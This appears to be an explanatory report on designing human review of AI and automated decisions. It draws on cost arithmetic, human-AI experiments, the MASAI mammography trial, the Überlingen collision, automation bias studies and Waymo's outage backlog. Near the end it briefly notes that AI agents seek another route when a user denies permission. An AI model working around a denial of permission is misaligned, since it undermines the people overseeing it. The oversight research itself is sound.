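Let *p* be the machine's error rate, *d* the reviewer's detection rate, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Let *E* be the cost of an error, *O* the cost of a wrongful override and *R* the cost of reviewing one case. Without a reviewer, the average loss per case is *p* × *E*. With a reviewer, the errors that get through cost *p* × (1 − *d*) × *E*, the wrongful overrides cost (1 − *p*) × *w* × *O*, and the review itself costs *R*. The reviewer reduces the total loss when:

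*p* × *d* × *E* > (1 − *p*) × *w* × *O* + *R*

Suppose a reviewer catches 40 per cent of errors and wrongly overrides 1 per cent of correct outputs. Each missed error or wrongful override costs 1,000, and each review costs 2. If the machine is wrong 2 per cent of the time, catching errors saves an average of 8.00 a case, but wrongful overrides cost 9.80 and the review costs 2.00, so review loses 3.80 a case. If the machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time, catching errors saves 20.00 and the costs total 11.50, so review gains 8.50 a case. Review breaks even at an error rate of about 2.9 per cent. Even if reviews were free, this reviewer would do more harm than good at any error rate below about 2.4 per cent.

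Wrongful overrides matter so much because correct outputs far outnumber errors. Wrongful overrides are also easy to overlook. A bank finds out that a loan was bad when the borrower defaults, but it rarely learns that an applicant it rejected would have repaid. An organisation that counts only the errors its reviewers catch will record the saving of 8.00 but not the loss of 9.80.

Higher stakes do not necessarily make review worthwhile. If both kinds of mistake cost 2,000 instead of 1,000, review at a 2 per cent error rate loses 5.60 a case. Reducing the cost of a wrongful override helps. If the reviewer can only put a case on hold for a second look, and a needless hold costs 50, review at the same error rate gains 5.51 a case, provided the second look reaches the right answer.

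The detection rate is the least reliable figure in the calculation, because people who rarely see errors tend to stop looking for them. If this reviewer caught 20 per cent of errors instead of 40, review would lose 1.50 a case even if the machine got 5 per cent of cases wrong. The cost of an error is an average, so it has to include the rare mistakes that cost far more than the others.

Organisations can have people review only the riskiest cases. Suppose the machine makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and ten of them are among the 100 cases it scores as riskiest. With the original figures, reviewing all 1,000 cases loses 3,800, while reviewing only the riskiest 100 gains 2,900. This works only if the risk score picks out the errors, so someone still has to check a random sample of the cases the machine rates as safe.

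### What experiments have found

Few organisations have their own figures for this calculation, but experiments give some idea of how often people improve on a machine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They registered their plan in advance and included only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

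People who used AI did better than people without it, with a *g* of 0.64. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People were better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
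| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

One of the studies they pooled shows the pattern clearly because participants did different tasks with AI that was equally accurate on each. When they had to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent, so people introduced more errors than they corrected. When they had to identify birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that this is because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but they did not test this explanation.

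Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer to them, made no significant difference on average. This suggests that better explanations may not fix a weak review process.

These results do not show that people should hand over to AI every decision it makes better on average. The experiments varied widely, and the tasks may not resemble real work. Most measured overall accuracy, which counts trivial and disastrous mistakes equally, so a person who lowers the average may still be worth having if they prevent the disasters. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person received input from the AI and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task in advance and gave each part to the person or the AI, whichever was better at it. Their average result was positive, but too uncertain to support a conclusion.

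The experiments also predate current AI. If AI has since overtaken people at more tasks, giving a person the final say is now likely to reduce accuracy in more decisions, unless people have also become better at using AI. The question-answering teams studied in 2026 still passed over some correct advice from AI, which suggests that people could use it better. The larger addition to the evidence since 2024 comes from breast screening, where researchers have tested dividing the work in advance on real patients.

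### Allocation by risk in breast screening

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. The second reading finds few extra cancers: Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate of 0.44 for every 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 additional readings. Breast radiologists are scarce in many countries. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could direct the second reading to the women most likely to need it.

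Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual two readers or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also flagged roughly the riskiest 1 per cent, and the radiologists were instructed to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. For scores of 8 and above, it marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were to read the image before looking at the marks.

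The researchers also limited the risks. A radiologist read every image, so no woman got the all-clear from the AI alone. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read images alone, and if the program failed to process an image, the woman received the standard reading.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists made 44.2 per cent fewer readings in the AI group (61,248 against 109,692). The radiologists still found more cancers in that group (338 against 262), with almost the same number of false alarms (772 against 765). Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive.

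Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that interval is an 18 per cent increase, just below the 20 per cent that the researchers had decided in advance to accept. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the lighter workload did not cause many more missed cancers, but it does not show that AI reduced them.

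At these rates, the AI group had about 11 fewer interval cancers and 76 more cancers found at screening. So most of the additional cancers would probably not have been discovered before the next screening, which might have found many of them. Some might never have caused harm.

The radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent of the women the program had flagged as extra-high risk. Recalling all the flagged women would have added about 400 to the 1,110 they did recall. The radiologists used the program to decide where to look and rejected its false alarms themselves.

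The trial cannot show whether the single reader was needed for the low-risk images, because it had no group whose images were read by AI alone. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, did test AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 98 per cent as many cancers as two radiologists, while one radiologist with AI found 104 per cent as many. The confidence intervals overlap, so the radiologist's contribution to detection may have been small.

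The researchers introduced MASAI's risk scores, marks and single reading together, so it is also unclear which helped most. An expert comment in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists. Results from other countries are encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 in a German study of 463,094 women, and from 7.0 to 8.2 in Denmark's national programme, where the reading workload fell by a third. Neither was a randomised trial, so other differences may explain part of the improvement.

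Copying the arrangement elsewhere requires a risk score that works as well as this one. In earlier studies of the same program, examinations with a score of 10 included 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, but only 45 per cent of the interval cancers. Most of the cancers that radiologists had previously missed would therefore still have gone to a single reader. A company that wants to sort its invoices or job applications this way should first find out how many of its worst mistakes get a low risk score.

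### Who prevails when person and machine disagree

In the MASAI trial, everybody knew that the radiologists decided whom to recall. Two flight crews over southern Germany had no such clarity on the night of 1 July 2002. A Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 passenger plane were converging at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict too late. He was working alone while a colleague rested, a practice his employer had tolerated for years.

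Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, instructs the crew to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air-accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

1. At 21:34:42 both systems warned their crews of nearby traffic.
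2. The controller, who had just seen the danger, told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly.
3. At 21:34:56, as the Tupolev's crew began to descend, their TCAS issued an instruction to climb. The Boeing's TCAS issued an instruction to descend, and its crew obeyed.
4. Three seconds later the Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the system said "climb". The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.
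5. At 21:35:19 the Boeing's crew reported their descent to the controller.
6. At 21:35:32 the aircraft collided. All 71 people on board died.

The crews had 36 seconds between the conflicting instructions and the collision, and the rules they had learned did not agree. The Tupolev's operations manual gave priority to the controller's instructions and the crew's own lookout, and treated TCAS as an additional aid. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow it when it conflicted with the controller. International rules warned pilots not to manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction, but let them use their best judgement. BFU counted these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident.

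The journalist David Learmount reported that several pilots from British and Danish airlines and the Royal Air Force said they would probably have followed the controller's urgent instructions, as the captain did, although they knew this was against their own procedures. Carelessness or Russian practice alone therefore doesn't explain his choice.

Either source of instructions would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. If both had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If both had followed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed level, because he had not told it to descend, and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. They collided because each crew followed a different source. A rule about which one to follow is therefore valuable even before anyone has settled which is more accurate.

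There were good reasons to choose TCAS. The systems had each other's position and had already coordinated opposite manoeuvres, while the controller did not know what instructions either crew had received from its system. After the accident the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, clarified that pilots must follow the system's instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, the European air-traffic organisation, considers TCAS instructions to take precedence over everything except fundamentals like avoiding the ground.

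People may not follow a rule even when it is clear. According to SKYbrary's *A319 / PRM1, en-route, near Fribourg Switzerland, 2011*, an experienced crew flying a small jet over Switzerland broke company procedures by obeying a controller's clearance to descend despite a climb instruction from their collision-avoidance system (TCAS). They passed 0.6 nautical miles from an airliner and within 50 feet of its altitude. The investigators could not explain why the crew obeyed the controller.

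### When the machine should have the last word

Several features of the decision favour letting TCAS prevail. The crew has too little time to work out who is right. The system has information that neither the crew nor the controller has. Its instruction is safe only if the other crew carries out the matching one, so a pilot who improvises can disrupt a plan he cannot see. Its authority covers only a change of height for less than a minute, after which the crew returns to the controller's instructions. When a decision has most of these features, the machine's instruction should normally prevail.

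People may still need a right to refuse, but its limits have to be clear beforehand. American guidance from 2001, which BFU quotes, let pilots depart from a TCAS instruction if following it would endanger the flight or if they definitely had the other aircraft in sight. Both exceptions rely on information that the crew can have and the system may lack. German guidance added that a crew that decided not to follow an instruction should still never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. This left room for human judgement but ruled out the override most likely to cause a collision. A hospital could similarly let a nurse reduce or delay a dose that a program recommends, but require a second opinion to increase it.

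Where an action can be stopped safely, the person and the machine can each have the power to stop it, so that it goes ahead only when both agree. This causes more needless stops. If a nurse and a dosing program each wrongly stop 1 per cent of correct doses, independently of each other, together they stop about 2 per cent. The arrangement would not have helped at Überlingen, because two aircraft on a collision course cannot stop in the air while somebody decides.

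Slower decisions can also be automated if the organisation has found from its own figures that human review makes the results worse, and if somebody can correct the mistakes afterwards. People are then more useful hearing appeals than approving every case. An appeal usually brings new information, such as a document the program never received, and appealed cases are likely to contain more errors than average.

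People still have to set the machine's limits. In the MASAI trial, people decided that a score of 10 required two radiologists, and that they would accept at most 20 per cent more interval cancers. More accurate software could not have made those choices, because they depended on how many missed cancers a lighter workload was worth.

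## Design the decision so that the person judges and does not merely approve

A bank may decide that only a person can close a customer's account, and then give that person a screen with a recommendation and a button marked "Approve". What the reviewer sees, in what order, and how much work it takes to disagree help determine whether the reviewer judges the case or just clicks the button. These choices affect the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer catches, and so whether the review is worth its cost.

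### How advice changes judgement

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested how wrong advice affects specialists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

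The experiment used a simulated AI whose suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a product in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. It therefore shows that even experts are susceptible, but not how often they would make mistakes at work, where AI errors are rarer and people have less reason to look out for them.

A suggestion can act as an anchor, a starting point that pulls later judgements towards it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 23.3 per cent of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3 per cent without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3 per cent as unremarkable with or without AI. With so few readers, this is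 weak evidence that experience gives full protection, and Dratsch's very experienced radiologists were not fully protected.

Advice can also make people look less carefully. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined images with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, they found a median of 71 per cent without it and 39 per cent with it. The absence of marks is therefore also a kind of advice, and it leads to errors of omission.

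Advice influences what evidence people collect over many decisions. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had physicians treat 60 fictitious patients for a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whatever their label. The physicians saw each result immediately, but they still treated 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56 per cent of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

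In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without the drug. The correct rating of its effectiveness was therefore zero, but the physicians gave it 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other. On average they left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had few untreated cases to compare with the recoveries they saw after treatment. The results they saw contradicted the labels, but most physicians did not use those results. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting a classification may be reasonable when the disease is unfamiliar and there is no patient history.

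The same problem occurs with human advice. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they were told it came from an AI or from a human expert. Training may not remove the problem. In a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, those given advice containing deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it did not test whether the course helped.

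### When the program gets worse

All these experiments used advice of roughly constant quality. In practice, a program that has worked well for months can start to fail, for example because a sensor has changed, and an organisation may count on its reviewers to notice.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people notice when a system malfunctions. The 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students and the rest physicians, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from a program. The researchers told them that the program had been 96 per cent accurate in testing. It was actually right on 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the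 last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further clue that something had broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. They did worse than the program in the first block and better than it in the later blocks. In those later blocks they still did worse than people judging alone, so the advice lowered their accuracy even though they rejected some of it. After the experiment, only 12.5 per cent mentioned unprompted that the program had become less reliable, and 37.5 per cent did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

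Half of the participants had to record their own answer before they saw the program's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think first. It did not improve their final answers. In the last block, where all the advice was wrong, this group detected the error and answered correctly 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the group that saw the advice first. People who had just reached the correct answer on their own often gave it up after seeing the advice.

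The physicians' answers before seeing the advice were about as accurate at the end as at the start, but the physicians became less confident in them. This confidence had clearly fallen by the third block, while their trust in the program did not clearly fall until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians questioned themselves before they questioned the AI. Something similar may happen in ordinary use. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists sometimes kept their rating but changed how confident they were in it, and the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

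Deferring to a good program is often sensible. Suppose a physician is right about 80 per cent of recordings and makes mistakes independently of a program that is right about 96 per cent. In 100 recordings they will disagree on about 22, and the program will be right on 19 of those, so she should usually accept its answer. If the program's accuracy drops to 50 per cent, they will disagree on 50 recordings and she will be right on 40 of them. She should then usually keep her own answer, but she can't tell from any single disagreement that the program's accuracy has dropped.

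Disagreements have more than doubled, but in a run of ten recordings that means about five instead of two, which is easy to blame on a difficult batch or a bad day. An organisation that records thousands of first judgements could see the change quickly, although it would still have to find out whether the program or the people had got worse. Recording a judgement before the advice appears can therefore be useful even if it doesn't improve the decision at hand.

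### Does judging first help?

Earlier research was more encouraging about the decision itself. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on AI, though participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

A newer experiment, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), also supports judging first. Trainee teachers chose a teaching plan, and a reason for it, in each of 12 classroom scenarios. Half of the AI recommendations were sound and half contained an error. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, on the assumption that the quiet student was not engaged.

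| | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct when the advice was sound | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first did about as well as a third group that had no AI. Judging first did not clearly worsen performance when the advice was sound, though the study was too small to rule out a modest decline. All the participants came from one Chinese university, and Yan did not register the analysis in advance. The same panel of experts both approved the answers and checked the recommendations.

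In a third experiment, 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that their final accuracy was about the same whether they judged before or after seeing the AI's prediction. However, those who saw the prediction first then reconsidered their answer with it hidden, so everyone judged once without the prediction in view.

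The type of evidence people had may explain part of the conflict. A trainee teacher who has judged first can point to something in the scenario, such as the student's notes, that contradicts the advice. A physician who has listened to a heart sound has only an impression, which is hard to defend when a program with a stated accuracy of 96 per cent disagrees. None of the three experiments tested this explanation.

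Chance may also have played a part. The heart-sound experiment had only 24 people in each group. Calculated from the published averages and spreads, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap in the last block runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The two groups' results diverged over the four blocks by more than chance would easily explain, but it is too early to conclude that judging first does harm. The evidence better supports the conclusion that judging first did not protect people when the program was failing.

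There is also a case for showing advice early. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues) cites research in which suggestions improved physicians' diagnoses if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. If a program is usually right and errors do little harm, an organisation may reasonably show its advice first. For a key decision, having the reviewer judge first seems worth the extra time when they can base the judgement on specific facts, which they should record with the verdict.

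### Explanations

An explanation can make both good and bad advice more persuasive, even though it is meant to help people tell them apart. Xu and colleagues asked lay people to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles with the help of an AI that was right on ten of every 12 images. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others saw the prediction with an explanation written by a language model.

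| What the lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The explanation raised average accuracy because the AI was usually right. It would have done more harm than good only if a mistake on an image that the AI got wrong were nearly four times as harmful as a mistake on one that it got right, which might be the case in some key decisions. The explanations rarely contained invented details. When the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, the language model described the mole's real features, such as its uneven shape, in terms that fitted the wrong diagnosis.

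The physicians had a harder task, naming the disease from a photograph, and wrong advice hardly affected them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, which is plausible because medical students relied on the AI more when they did the same task. But the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5 per cent of the time without AI, so there were few correct answers for wrong advice to change.

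Spitzer and colleagues obtained the most favourable result for explanations. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, with either no AI advice or one of three kinds. Radiologists who saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right more often than the others. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of radiologists without AI, 9.7 points higher than that of those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses, and 7.2 points higher than that of those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

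It is less clear that the reasoning helped them catch errors. The AI was right in 80 per cent of cases when it produced the reasoning and 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis. When it was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30 per cent of the time with the reasoning and 25 to 31 per cent without. On the cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference. Radiologists followed wrong advice much more often when it came as a list. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they gave it as their answer 63 to 80 per cent of the time, perhaps because a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. These rates of following wrong advice are rough because they come from only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format.

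Giving people more freedom does not necessarily make them think harder. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 228 critical-care physicians made difficult treatment decisions with help from an AI that performed poorly on such cases. Those who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3 per cent of the time, whereas following every recommendation would have given 31.8 per cent. Those who saw a less prescriptive form of advice chose it 42.9 per cent of the time. The researchers think that a definite but weak proposal prompted physicians to reconsider the case.

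Explanations may also do very little. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study in which clinicians using a systematically biased AI were right 61.7 per cent of the time without explanations and 63.9 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments and also found that explanations made no significant difference on average.

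Explanations may help when people can check them and mislead when they cannot, which would explain an average effect near zero. Sánchez proposes a similar account of AI advice in general, arguing that a radiologist can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, but that checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Many explanations are also approximations computed after the prediction, so they may not reflect how the program reached it. A few separate claims, each linked to something the reviewer can inspect, are therefore safer than a persuasive paragraph.

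### Confidence, evidence and effort

A program can also display a confidence score with each answer. This helps only if the score is lower when the answer is wrong. The hospital program that reads pounds as kilograms would show its usual score, because it calculates correctly from the wrong weight. A single figure for overall accuracy can also do harm. In the heart-sound experiment, the figure of 96 per cent was higher than the program's real accuracy from the start, and the gap kept growing. An organisation that displays such a figure has to keep it up to date and say which cases it comes from. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends that a program give no answer for inputs it cannot handle, which leaves the reviewer no wrong suggestion to follow.

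Showing the raw evidence beside the advice is necessary, but people may not use it. Schlicker's participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, and the physicians treating fictitious patients saw every outcome. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, so the evidence should be easy to compare with the advice. A running table of recoveries with and without the drug under each label would have made the error in the labels much easier to see than 60 separate results did. The reviewer should also have to use the evidence to answer a question, which is harder to do without thinking than pressing a button next to it.

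The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a favourable attitude towards AI. Vinas and colleagues found no such effect of attitudes among the physicians they studied. Whether or not attitudes matter, an organisation can change its software more easily than its employees' opinions. On many approval screens, accepting takes one click but rejecting opens a form, which adds the kind of effort that made corrections less likely in the experiment.

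Asking for a written reason can make this worse. Organisations often require one only for an override, to discourage careless rejections and leave a record, which makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. Requiring a reason for every decision removes the imbalance, but reviewers may soon paste in the same sentence each time, the problem Bainbridge saw with operators' logs. There is little direct evidence on whether required reasons improve decisions. A short factual entry that differs from case to case, such as the weight a nurse has just measured, is at least harder to fill in without looking.

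### One approval screen, redesigned

Suppose a bank's program flags an account that received £640 from each of 14 people in a week and then sent £8,960 to one company. Criminals often move stolen money through other people's accounts in this way. The bank has written to the customer, who replied that she was collecting money for a group holiday. She attached the travel company's invoice, which the program does not read.

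The bank's present screen shows "Close account: 94% risk" in red, above a fluent paragraph about money laundering. One click approves the closure. To keep the account open, the reviewer must write a justification and get a manager's signature. The payments are behind one tab and the customer's reply is behind another. A busy reviewer could easily close the account without opening either. The bank could improve the screen in six steps:

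1. Put the payments and the customer's reply at the top and hide the recommendation. The reviewer then sees the equal payments and the invoice before anything on the screen suggests a crime.
2. Replace "Approve closure?" with "What were these payments for?" The reviewer records an answer, the document or payment that supports it, and a provisional decision to close the account, keep it open or ask for more information.
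3. Show the recommendation next, as separate claims with links to the payments. The reviewer can confirm that 14 people paid in and that the money left within days. The screen also lists what the program did not use, in this case the customer's reply. The reviewer can then see that each claim is true but that the conclusion does not follow.
4. Replace "94% risk" with a dated record of results, such as "Of the last 200 accounts with a similar score that we investigated fully, 150 were involved in crime."
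5. Make agreeing and disagreeing equally easy. Whatever the decision, the reviewer names the fact that settled it. If the bank wants a manager's signature, it should require one for closures, because they do more harm to an innocent customer, and not for disagreement with the program.
6. Save the first judgement, the recommendation and the final decision, as the thyroid review advises. The bank can then see how often the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one, as well as how often it corrected a mistake.

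The evidence for these steps is uneven. Experiments have produced conflicting results on the benefit of judging first, and the fifth step rests mainly on the annotation experiment. The third and fourth are reasonable inferences from studies of other designs. Even in Yan's experiment, people who judged first copied about a quarter of the misleading recommendations in full, so the bank would still need an appeal process for customers whose accounts it wrongly closed.

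When people have less time to decide, they need a shorter version. On the hospital ward, the nurse could weigh the patient and enter the result before the program displays a dose. If the new weight differed from the recorded one by more than a set amount, the program would withhold the dose until somebody had found out why. This would take a minute or two and catch mix-ups between pounds and kilograms without anyone having to judge whether the dose looks right.

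The bank's full sequence takes much longer. If the old screen took 30 seconds a case and the new one takes six minutes, a reviewer can handle 60 cases in six hours instead of 720. The bank can use the new screen only if it sends its reviewers far fewer cases.

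## Match the number of decisions to the people who must make them

If the bank's program flags 600 accounts a day and each review takes six minutes, the bank needs ten reviewers working six hours each. With only five, it has to send them fewer cases, let a queue build up, or accept reviews that take three minutes instead of six. Rushed reviews are the easiest of these to overlook, because the bank's records still show a human decision on every account.

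Planning for the average day is not enough either, because a single event often causes many requests at once. Slow answers also do the most harm at those times.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

When the software in one of Waymo's driverless taxis has low confidence about what to do, it can send a question to a remote human assistant. The software can use or reject the assistant's advice.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they occasionally request confirmation from a person. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came so close together that a backlog formed, and some cars stood in the road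 waiting for an answer.

Waymo's robotaxis stalled 1,593 times during the December power outage in San Francisco, according to company data reported by The Voice of San Francisco, a local news outlet. Just over 800 cars entered the affected area, so some stopped more than once. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is therefore a count of stoppages. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve a car by hand. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

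City staff trying to get the cars moved had to wait in a separate queue. They called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, called the event an "operational management failure" in comments reported by Fortune (2025), and did not think the cars' software had failed.

Waymo has not disclosed how many assistants were working that night. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reports about 70 on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles each. Even if the number in December was similar, the ratio would not show whether it was enough, because the assistants respond to requests from the cars and do not watch them continuously. If each response takes 30 seconds and each of the 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, 70 assistants would be busy about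 a third of the time. If 800 cars each sent a request every five minutes, those cars alone would need 80 assistants.

Outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven self-driving companies it questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

### How a short spike makes a long queue

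Suppose ten reviewers can together clear ten requests a minute and usually receive six. Then an event raises the number they receive to 30 a minute for 20 minutes.

During the 20-minute spike, the queue grows by 20 requests a minute, which leaves 400 waiting at the end. If the reviewers take requests in order, the last one to arrive during the spike waits 40 minutes. Ordinary requests keep coming at six a minute, so the queue shrinks by only four a minute and takes another 100 minutes to clear, bringing the total disruption to two hours.

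Recovery time depends heavily on how much capacity is normally unused. If the same ten reviewers usually received nine requests a minute, the backlog of 400 would take 400 minutes to clear. A manager who gives reviewers more routine work to keep them busy may not notice the slower recovery until the next spike.

Delays can also create more requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith observed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. He speculated that a poor system for ranking and assigning requests could make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of staff would cause. In the example, if cars stuck behind other waiting cars added five requests a minute after the spike, the reviewers would receive 11 a minute and handle 10, so the queue would never clear. AI agents can also add to their own queue. As *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes, agents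 are designed to look for another route when a user denies them permission, so one refusal may lead to another request.

Hiring enough reviewers for the peak would prevent the backlog, but it would take 30 people, who would be busy only 20 per cent of the time on an ordinary day. Few organisations would pay for that, and long idle periods make it harder for people to stay alert.

### Waymo's remedy: fewer confirmations

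Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution when it was first deploying its cars, and is now adapting them to its present scale. It has responded to the overload partly by reducing how much people have to check. The company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, and Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told a city hearing in March 2026 that cars at dark traffic lights in such an outage no longer need to contact an assistant. Waymo has also introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first and given its hotline staff more training.

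This may well be right. A confirmation is worth having if the assistant often corrects the car and answers before the wait becomes dangerous. Waymo has not published how often its assistants' answers changed what a car did at a dark signal, so nobody outside the company can tell what protection the cars have lost. Assistants can also introduce errors. Markey's office cites a case investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency, in which an assistant gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car then illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

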